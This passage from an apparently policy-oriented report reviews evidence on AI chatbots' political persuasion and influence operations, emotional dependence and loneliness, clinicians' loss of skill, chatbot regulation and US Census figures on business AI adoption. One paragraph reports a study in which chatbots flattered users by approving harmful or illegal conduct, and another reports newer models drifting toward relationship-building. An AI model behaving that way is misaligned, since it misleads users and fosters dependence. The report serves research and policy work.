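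*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the idea that a model's persuasive effect depends on whether it is instructed to persuade. Models told to argue a side changed people's attitudes considerably, while ordinary informational conversations with the same models had no detectable effect, even though the models had measurable political leanings.

The UK AI Security Institute's summary of its own trials, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, calls widespread fears about chatbots and elections "somewhat exaggerated". That is fair for the use it tested, but the trials covered one country, four subjects and short sessions, and left out models known for strong political bias. They also compared chatbots with a search engine without AI summaries, which is no longer how most people search.

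### From a laboratory effect to an effect on the electorate

An experiment measures the change among people who have the conversation. The effect on a whole electorate also depends on how many voters have such a conversation and how much of the change lasts until polling day. As a rough formula:

effect on the electorate = effect per conversation × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts

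Suppose a campaign's chatbot shifts the attitudes of the voters it reaches by 10 points, and 40% of that effect remains after a month, as in the one-month follow-up. If it reaches 10% of voters a month before the vote, the average attitude across the electorate on election day moves by 10 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.4 points. If the conversations took place ten months before the vote, the shift would be 0.14 points, based on the 14% of the effect that remained in the later study. If the chatbot reached only 1% of voters a month before the vote, the shift would be 0.04 points.

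The 0.4 is a shift on a scale of agreement, not a share of votes. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in five moved by 50. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 on a tax proposal still opposes it, and someone who changes sides on the tax may still vote for the same party. Rival campaigns could also use equally good chatbots and cancel much of each other's effect.

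The formula could also give too low an answer because it counts only one conversation per voter. A regular chatbot user may have hundreds in a year, and nobody has shown how the effects of many persuasive conversations add up. heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* describes studies before elections in the United States, Britain and Poland in which some preferences shifted by around 10 percentage points, and a far smaller shift would matter in a close race.

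#### The cost of reaching voters

Of the figures in the calculation, reach has the least evidence behind it. The 13% of British voters who used chatbots for politics were mostly asking general-purpose chatbots questions, whereas a campaign would have to draw people into a conversation with its own chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what that costs.

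The first two experiments involved about 10,400 people in all. In one, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees, while another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. In the second experiment, on three issues, a newer model did no better than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. The experiments used Claude models from October 2024 and February 2025 and instructed them to build rapport, so these models may have been less persuasive than the fact-heavy ones in the later AISI work.

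Chen and colleagues then bought advertisements from Meta, Facebook's parent company, inviting people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If each conversation has a 5% chance of winning someone over, the cost is $74 per persuaded voter. Paying people a dollar to take part brought this down to $53, and recruiting through a survey company brought it down to $48. They estimated that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter.

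The chatbots' advantage in this comparison depends on uneven assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot's effect would be as large in the real world as in their survey. For video, they asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain when viewers were not paid to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. With the median, video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. The researchers acknowledged the uneven treatment and called for better estimates.

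The evidence about scale was stronger. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid advertisement, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the advertisement reached half of all American adults and the response rate stayed the same, the campaign would win over about 57,000 people.

### Influence campaigns in the field

Governments also look for influence campaigns already under way. In 2021, France set up Viginum, a service attached to the prime minister's office, to detect and describe foreign digital interference. Viginum had documented 259 cases of manipulation by April 2026 and linked 174 of them to foreign interference, according to *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen* (2026), a paper from the French government's planning body, the Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan.

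In an interview with the French think tank IRIS (2026), Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, said the service had found four foreign operations during the campaign for the March 2026 municipal elections. Known pro-Russian groups ran two of them. Viginum reported that another, which it calls Rokh Solis, tried to divide the public by exploiting the Muslim community. The operation ran on several platforms, made many attempts to amplify its content artificially, and promoted putting up posters in Marseille, but few people saw it online before the vote.

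Viginum can describe an operation's accounts, methods and visibility, but it has no control group, so it can't tell how many people an operation persuaded. AISI's experiments measure changes of mind, but only in conversations that the researchers arranged and paid for.

AI companies have a third kind of evidence, because they can see what operators ask their models to do. In October 2026 OpenAI described two campaigns and banned the accounts behind them. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that in one, Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official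 denials.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the US-Iran conflict in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft pitches to editors and write social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) likewise reported that stories in established media appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did.

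The operators of both campaigns used AI as a writing assistant, and OpenAI thought the campaigns closely resembled those from before AI. Antoniuk did not describe either campaign using a chatbot to argue with voters one at a time, as the experiments did. A government that monitored only chatbot conversations would have missed both campaigns, and persuasion experiments would not have given it an estimate of their effect, since readers of a planted article never talk to the model that helped write it.

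### The risk that a state ends up policing opinion

A government office that studies how opinions change may come to decide which opinions are acceptable. Officials could start by investigating forged documents from abroad, move on to domestic groups that repeat the same claims, and end by treating opposition to the government as manipulation. Research on persuasion could also help a government promote its own policies. In April 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed his department's office for countering foreign disinformation, which he accused of spending public money to censor Americans.

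Some governments use such methods against their critics. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help discrediting Japan's prime minister and editing reports on wider covert operations. OpenAI took these as signs of a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent.

The objection is weaker against experiments than against monitoring of public debate. AISI's participants agreed to take part, and the researchers did not need to monitor what anyone else said. The researchers compared political positions from left and right without judging which was correct, and they checked only the models' claims for factual accuracy. AISI also has no power to regulate, so it could not remove a post or punish its author.

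Viginum watches real political speech, so it needs stricter limits. An official told a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that Viginum's founding decree defines its remit by four criteria, the first of which is a foreign connection. That requirement protects French citizens with unpopular views better than a general mandate against falsehood would. But investigators often cannot know where a campaign comes from until they have examined it. Of Viginum's 259 cases, 85 had no established link to foreign interference, which suggests that it sometimes looks closely at speech that may turn out to be domestic.

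Publishing the evidence lets outsiders check such judgements, though governments may be reluctant to do so when an ally is under suspicion. In a debate in the Assemblée nationale, the opposition member François Piquemal asked whether ministers would publish a report on interference or keep it a state secret, whether they would summon Israel's ambassador, and whether Viginum would get the means to complete its investigations. Publishing the evidence would address his concern that the state might reveal too little, as well as the separate concern about censorship.

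Governments can also respond without restricting what anyone says. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning, shown to randomly chosen participants before a chatbot tried to change their views, and found that it gave some protection. Labelling the chatbot as an AI would probably do less, because Chen and colleagues found no difference in effect between a chatbot identified as an AI and one presented as human.

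If governments stopped this work, the public would depend more on reports from AI companies, which have interests of their own. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign of Chinese origin that targeted OpenAI and the building of data centres in the United States. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond the operators' own accounts, and acknowledged that they were exploiting existing public concerns about energy prices and the local effects of data centres. A developer could cite the report against a resident who raises those concerns at a planning meeting.

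## Research on emotional dependence and loss of skill

Researchers also study how weeks or months of conversation with AI affect people, whereas the persuasion experiments measured the effect of one conversation on an opinion. These researchers have to distinguish four things. Use is how often someone talks to an AI system, and for what. Emotional reliance is regular use for comfort, company or emotional support. Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to end, or that weakens their ability to manage without AI. Loss of skill is a decline in what someone can do unaided, and it can happen to people with no emotional attachment to the AI.

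A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening relies on it emotionally, but he isn't dependent on it if he forgets about it for a week when his daughter visits. He may be dependent if he keeps leaving the dinner table to get back to it. A survey that asks only how often he uses AI would record the same answer in both cases.

| What to measure | Usual method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Surveys and usage data | Shows nothing about effects |
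| Emotional reliance | Survey questions about purpose and frequency | Small changes in wording change the answer |
| Dependence | Rating scales for distress, or behaviour when access ends | Access seldom ends at a moment researchers can observe |
| Loss of skill | Performance without AI, before and after a period of using it | Needs a record from before the AI arrived |

### A survey of UK adults and a forum during an outage

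The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that 33% of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The report's summary gives the first figure as "over a third", which is slightly too high. The country has around 55 million adults, so 4% would be more than two million people.

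*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives the same percentages for the same number of people, who were about to start a month-long trial of chatbots. The sample resembled the UK population in the census, but people willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may already like AI more than other people do.

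Among those who had used AI in this way, 68% had turned to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and only 5% to products built for companionship. A government that monitored only companion apps would miss most emotional use. Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* describes another survey, of 2,000 people, in which a quarter of regular users looked to chatbots for "meaningful conversation". That figure is a share of regular users, not all adults, and it could include people who wanted to discuss a subject such as philosophy rather than get emotional support.

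For more direct evidence of dependence, the AI Security Institute looked at what people wrote when a companion service stopped working. It followed a Reddit forum for users of CharacterAI, which lets people talk to invented characters. The forum had about 2.5 million members and normally received about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June, posting rose to more than 30 times the average. Many posts were negative, and large numbers described anxiety, depression, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities. Some people asked other members for support.

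Researchers can survey people about how they would feel without their chatbot, but many respondents have never lost access to it. An outage cuts off access at a time users didn't choose, and researchers can then observe what they do. Outages can also show differences between people who report the same daily use. For example, one might go to bed early while another lies awake refreshing the page.

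The forum posts do not show how common such distress is. Thirty times the normal rate is about 1,000 posts an hour, so even if each came from a different person, only about one member in 2,500 posted in that hour. Members who didn't mind the outage had little reason to write. Some posts may have been jokes, and people also complain when a bank's website or an online game goes down. It would help to compare the reaction with outages of other services and to interview a random sample of users the following day.

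### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's manner causes attachment. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the internal activity of a model, Llama 3.1 70B, while it wrote. Adding the vector made the model warm, humorous and inclined to talk about feelings and experiences as if it had them. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers produced five versions of the model by multiplying the vector by different numbers between −1 and +1.

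Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal and emotional subjects or UK policy. Of these participants, 89% finished. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 points |
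| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |
| Reliance, such as wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions | 2.7 points |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | 2.5 points |
| Helpfulness | 0.2 points (no reliable difference) |

Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet their sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, especially with the warm versions, and mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. For 23% of participants, attachment rose while enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependence, because people with addictions also keep wanting things they enjoy less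 and less. They estimated that there would be one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional.

Participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies, and on average participants were no more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones.

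This attachment did not measurably improve participants' mental health. The warm versions briefly lifted mood after each conversation, but after a month, participants who used them were no less lonely, anxious or depressed than those who used the cold versions. People who talked about emotional subjects finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy, but no worse than those who had a single conversation. The policy group had improved, perhaps because talking daily about subjects like housing or taxes was good for them.

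A supervised study of a few minutes' use a day may understate the effects on someone who talks to an AI companion for hours at night. It may also overstate attachment, since the researchers arranged the daily contact and many participants might otherwise have stopped. The results describe the general population and don't show how people already in a mental health crisis are affected.

The researchers also gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and scored how much each model tried to build a relationship. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a steering strength of about 0.3, and attachment in the trial peaked at around 0.5, so newer models had been moving towards the strength that produced the most attachment. This can happen without developers intending it, because they often train models on people's ratings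 of short conversations, when a warm manner appeals most.

### Acting on a chatbot's advice

People can also rely on AI for decisions. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a subject. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of eight versions of an advice-giving chatbot or to a control group that talked about hobbies.

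Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received tips about hobbies. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. Giving the chatbot personal details about the participant raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The advice did little for wellbeing. Right after the conversation, participants who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Participants who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of hobby tips. People who act on suggestions may simply be those who were ready to change something.

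The chatbot's advice was mostly safe. The researchers used a filter to catch harmful messages before participants saw them. On review, they judged 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. Ordinary chatbots lack this particular filter, and one conversation about a fairly mild problem is an easy test of safety.

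A larger weakness is that participants reported their own behaviour. Someone who told a researcher's chatbot that they would start running may be reluctant to admit that they never did. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested the effect of advice on a choice about money. About 600 people had a chance to win £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Participants preferred AI's advice to another person's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. AI did raise giving in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation test, perhaps because it was arguing for the charity. In this experiment, it was instructed only to advise on the decision.

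People also pay some attention to the reasons an AI gives. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. Flattering advice may be harder to resist. Stanford (2026) reported a study in *Science* in which chatbots often approved of users' conduct towards other people, even when it was harmful or illegal. The users became less empathetic and more certain that they were right, and they still preferred the agreeable chatbot.

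The 75.6% figure therefore gives governments a poor estimate of how many decisions AI changes. The 16-point gap between the advice and control groups is more useful, but it compares two kinds of conversation with a chatbot. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot or discussed the same problem with a friend.

### Whether loneliness comes before or after

Surveys often find that people who use AI for company are lonelier than others. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) describes a Gallup study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

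Several explanations could fit this result. A student who moves to a new city may become lonely and then start talking to a chatbot. The survey would find a lonely chatbot user even if the chatbot were making her feel better. Another student may talk to a chatbot so much that he stops calling his friends and becomes lonely. Or something else, such as illness or a family breakdown, may cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Gallup's researchers said their findings could not tell these explanations apart.

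Following people over time helps only partly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a project by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use on standard scales.

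Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for differences between them at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more because they had become lonelier. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the cause is also unclear because the study had no group without a chatbot.

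The factors that Fang and colleagues randomised had small effects. For the same time spent, people using either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people using text, but the advantages disappeared with heavy use. People assigned personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own subjects. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, emotional subjects increased reliance. The two results need not conflict, since Kirk and colleagues compared emotional conversations with political ones and used different questions. They suggest that a regulator should not base a rule on a single measurement scale.

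Taking AI away from randomly chosen people is a better way to find the direction of causation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid people to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Unlike the CharacterAI outage, the experiment had a comparison group and included answers from people who had no complaints.

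The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. General wellbeing and mood did not change measurably.

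Few of these people had been using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection. In their written answers, 7.7% of the two-week group said they had turned to friends, family or colleagues for help or contact that they would otherwise have sought from AI. A question about a spreadsheet can give someone a reason to talk to a colleague, and a chatbot that answers it correctly removes that reason. This would be a clear diffusion harm, and a survey about AI companions would not detect it.

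The effect is small, and the trial needs to be repeated. Participants knew which group they were in, and some of those who stopped using AI may have made plans to fill the time. Participants also had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, so anyone who could not bear to stop probably declined to join. The trial therefore measured the effect of ordinary use on people who were fairly willing to give it up, and the people on the CharacterAI forum may be quite different. Even so, the trial is better evidence that AI use can cause loneliness than any of the correlations.

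### Doctors who work without the AI

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals track the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find at least one. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used an AI system performed without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those in the three months after.

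| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5, given the number of examinations. It persisted after the researchers adjusted for other differences they recorded.

The main objection is that the study was not randomised, so other things may have changed between the two periods, including the patients. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so it largely compared autumn with a pandemic winter, when different people may have come for examinations. If doctors used AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the remaining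 patients would be lower even if the doctors had lost no skill. Three months is also too short to tell a lasting decline from a period of adjustment.

The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians performing worse without AI after getting used to it. Some research on colonoscopy suggests the opposite. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal". A doctor using a system that keeps marking small growths could plausibly learn to see them, but could also learn to wait for the marker. Perhaps some doctors do one and some do the other.

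Any loss of skill has to be weighed against what AI adds while doctors are using it. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the disease and its treatment, cites a 2025 analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 20%. Applied to the Polish doctors' starting rate of 28.4%, that would give about 34% with AI, compared with 22.4% without it. At those rates, patients as a group would gain if doctors used AI in more than about half of examinations. This estimate combines figures from different studies and assumes that the whole Polish decline was real. The 20% figure may also be too high, because, as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* notes, more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned how much the systems help.

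The same Norwegian work shows how a state could monitor loss of skill. Norway has a national quality registry for these examinations, Gastronet, and one of its measures of quality is the share that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. If a registry also recorded whether AI was running, officials could compare each doctor's unaided results from year to year at little extra cost. Few occupations have anything similar. Nobody keeps a national record of how well solicitors draft contracts without AI, for example, and once most of them use it every day, it will be too late to collect figures from before they did.

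### Rules that make providers watch for harm

Some governments have started to make companies responsible for monitoring. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Since January 2026, their operators have had to maintain and publish a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also send a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break.

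From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. In late 2026 the law was in force, but this reporting had not begun. The counts will be hard to interpret. If a company's referrals double, its users may be in more distress, it may have twice as many users, or it may have become better at noticing distress. To tell which, the office would need the number of users and some measure of how well the company detects distress. The counts will also miss users who have stopped seeing friends but never mention suicide.

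In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a more direct form of monitoring in draft rules on human-like AI services. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and intervene when they found extreme distress or addiction. They would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The final rules may differ.

The draft asks companies for something close to what Kirk and colleagues measured, but companies would have to infer it from private conversations. A company that earns more when conversations run longer also has a reason to find that few of its customers are addicted. Because the provider controls the usage data, a regulator would need access to the provider's records, and its own staff able to test the method, to check these assessments.

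Time limits are easier to enforce but may apply to the wrong people. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became more attached over a month of conversations lasting five to ten minutes. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' study averaged 28 minutes a day. On an average day, that person would have seen neither the Chinese nor the Californian reminder.

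## The US Census Bureau's count of businesses that use AI

A government survey can cover businesses regardless of which AI product they use, unlike an AI company's usage data. The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023, apart from one break. The share that say they use it has risen from 3.7% to 25.0%, though nearly a third of that rise came from a change in the question.

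### How the survey works

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which also covers subjects such as demand, hiring and prices. According to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses every year and divides it into six panels of about 200,000. One panel receives the survey every two weeks, so each business receives it every 12 weeks. The sample includes businesses of all sizes that have employees, but excludes farms, railways, religious organisations and government. Businesses answer questions online about the previous two weeks and the next six months.

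Answering the survey is voluntary, and most businesses don't reply. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, put the average at about 20,000 replies per survey in late 2025, or one in ten of the businesses surveyed. The bureau weights the replies to correct for this. Suppose it writes to 300 small firms and 100 larger ones in Ohio, and 20 of each reply. Each small firm that replied stands for 15 firms, and each larger one for five. If two of the small firms and ten of the larger ones use AI, the raw share is 12 out of 40, or 30%. The weighted share is (2 × 15 + 10 × 5) ÷ 400, or 20%. The bureau makes one such adjustment by state and size, and another by industry and size.

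Weights can't correct for differences between the firms in a group that reply and those that don't. If firms that like new technology are more likely to answer an online survey, the estimated rate of AI use will be too high however carefully the bureau weights the replies. The top size group in these adjustments starts at 20 employees, so a firm with 25 may represent one with 25,000. Chance adds a smaller error, which with 20,000 replies could easily put a rate near 20% off by half a percentage point.

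### Three versions of one question

The original question asked whether the business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks, with examples such as machine learning and voice recognition. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses answered yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. Allen explains that the bureau chose narrow wording to capture significant use. But a furniture maker that wrote all its advertisements with a chatbot could honestly have answered no.

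A federal government shutdown stopped the survey from early October to mid-November 2025. When the survey resumed, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions". Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the bureau's figures, puts the first result at 17.3%. The bureau's own summary, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026), reported rates between 17% and 20% from December to May.

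| Collection dates | What the question asked about | First result | Last or latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to early October 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% | About 10% |
| 17 November 2025 to 18 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2% | 25.0% |

The rate therefore jumped by about 7 points over a six-week gap. Some of that must have been real growth. Poleg estimated in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* that adoption had been growing by 4.4 points a year since August 2024, which would add about half a point in six weeks. Adoption grew faster under the new wording, by about 8 points a year, which would add about one point. So the new wording probably accounts for 85% to 95% of the jump.

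The change raised the rate proportionally more in manufacturing than in professional services, such as law and consulting. By Allen's figures, the rate rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. A consultant who drafts reports with AI is using it to produce the service, so the old question already counted much of that use. A manufacturer is more likely to use AI in the office than on the production line, so the old question missed more of its use.

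The narrow question also gave a misleading picture of large companies. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the bureau's data that seemed to show AI use falling from around 14% to 12% among firms with 250 or more employees. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the broader question, the rate for these firms was about 30% by February 2026 and 41% by October. Large firms may have been adopting AI for marketing or software while their use of it in production stayed flat. The dip may also have been partly due to chance, since only about 2% of replies come from firms of that size.

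The survey's latest change came from an executive order rather than a concern about measurement. In September 2026 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Since 19 October the survey has used the new term, with a note that this was formerly called AI. The bureau also replaced the examples with more familiar ones, such as customer service agents and writing marketing material or code.

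The rate went from 24.6% to 24.2%, then to 25.0% two weeks later. A dip of 0.4 points could easily be chance. The unfamiliar name may also have led some firms to answer no while the clearer examples led others to answer yes. A statistical office can measure such effects by giving half of a panel the old question and half the new one for a few rounds. Without that overlap, anyone comparing 2025 with 2026 has to estimate the effect of the wording, as above.

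The survey also asks whether businesses expect to use AI within six months, and the answers have become a fairly good forecast. A July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared these expectations with later use, according to TechInformed. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% did by the second quarter of 2026.

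### Counting firms or counting workers

The bureau's headline rate counts every business equally. Suppose an economy has one firm with 1,000 workers, which uses AI, and nine firms with 10 workers each, which don't. One firm in ten uses AI, so the rate is 10%. But that firm employs 1,000 of the 1,090 workers, so the rate weighted by employment is about 92%.

The share of US firms that use AI is much higher when firms are weighted by employment. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a 2018 survey of 850,000 US firms that asked about five technologies, including machine learning and voice recognition. Fewer than 6% of the firms used any of them, but the employment-weighted share was just over 18%. In the Census Bureau's data for the winter of 2025–26, the unweighted share was 18% and the employment-weighted share was 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*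 (2026).

However, adoption doesn't rise steadily with firm size. In Willison's averages up to October 2026, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI, a slightly higher share than among firms with five to 19. The rate climbed above that size, reaching 33.5% for firms with 100 to 249 employees and 40.7% for the largest. An owner with two employees can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, and a large company has so many departments that at least one probably uses AI.

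A government needs the count by firm if it wants to help small businesses, and the count weighted by employment if it wants to know how many people work where AI might change their jobs. Neither gives the share of workers who use AI. If only 20 people in the 1,000-worker firm used it, they would be under 2% of all the workers in the example.

### What businesses reported about tasks and jobs

The Census Bureau has twice added a longer set of questions about AI, called a supplement. About 117,000 businesses, again around one in ten, answered the more recent one, according to the summary of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). Both supplements asked how AI had affected the business's total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok compares the two sets of answers.

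| Effect of AI on total employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These percentages probably cover only the firms that used AI. Only about 5% of all firms used AI at the time of the earlier supplement, so if the percentages covered all firms, nearly every AI user would have had to change its headcount. If 2% of the 18% of firms using AI in the later period cut jobs because of it, that is about one in 280 of all firms.

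AI use grew a lot between the two supplements, but the share of firms reporting cuts did not rise. This is good evidence that, by early 2026, few businesses believed they had cut staff because of AI. It is weaker evidence about the number of jobs, because a bank that cuts 5,000 jobs counts the same as a café that cuts one. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for firms of different sizes, which makes widespread but undetected cuts at large firms less likely. But managers may have left out hiring freezes like those in the call centres.

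A firm can also replace a task without replacing a worker. If software takes over matching invoices to payments, a bookkeeper may keep the job and spend the time chasing late payers instead. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms using AI used it only to help workers with their tasks, so at most about a third used it to replace any tasks. Of the firms that replaced tasks, 71% replaced only a small number.

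Job cuts were more common at firms that used AI in many business functions or had invested more in their operations to support it, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link with cuts once the researchers accounted for those two factors. These are correlations, and firms already shrinking may have turned to AI to save money. Still, they suggest that a government worried about jobs should track how deeply firms build AI into their operations, as well as how many use it.

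Among firms using AI, 57% used it in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. In the supplement, 23% of firms reported some use of AI by their workers, compared with 18% that reported using AI in a business function, so employees at some firms were using AI although the business had not formally adopted it.

### Why other surveys give higher rates

Allen reports that Crane, Green and Soto compared 16 surveys of AI use at work in the United States and found rates from about 5% to 40% in mid-2024. Recent figures differ even more.

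| Source | Date | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | December 2025 | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census supplement | November 2025 to January 2026 | Workers employed by firms that use AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Workers employed by firms that use AI, according to executives | 78% |
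| Ramp AI Index | September 2026 | Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | 56% |
| McKinsey survey | May to June 2026 | Respondents whose organisations regularly use AI | Nearly 90% |

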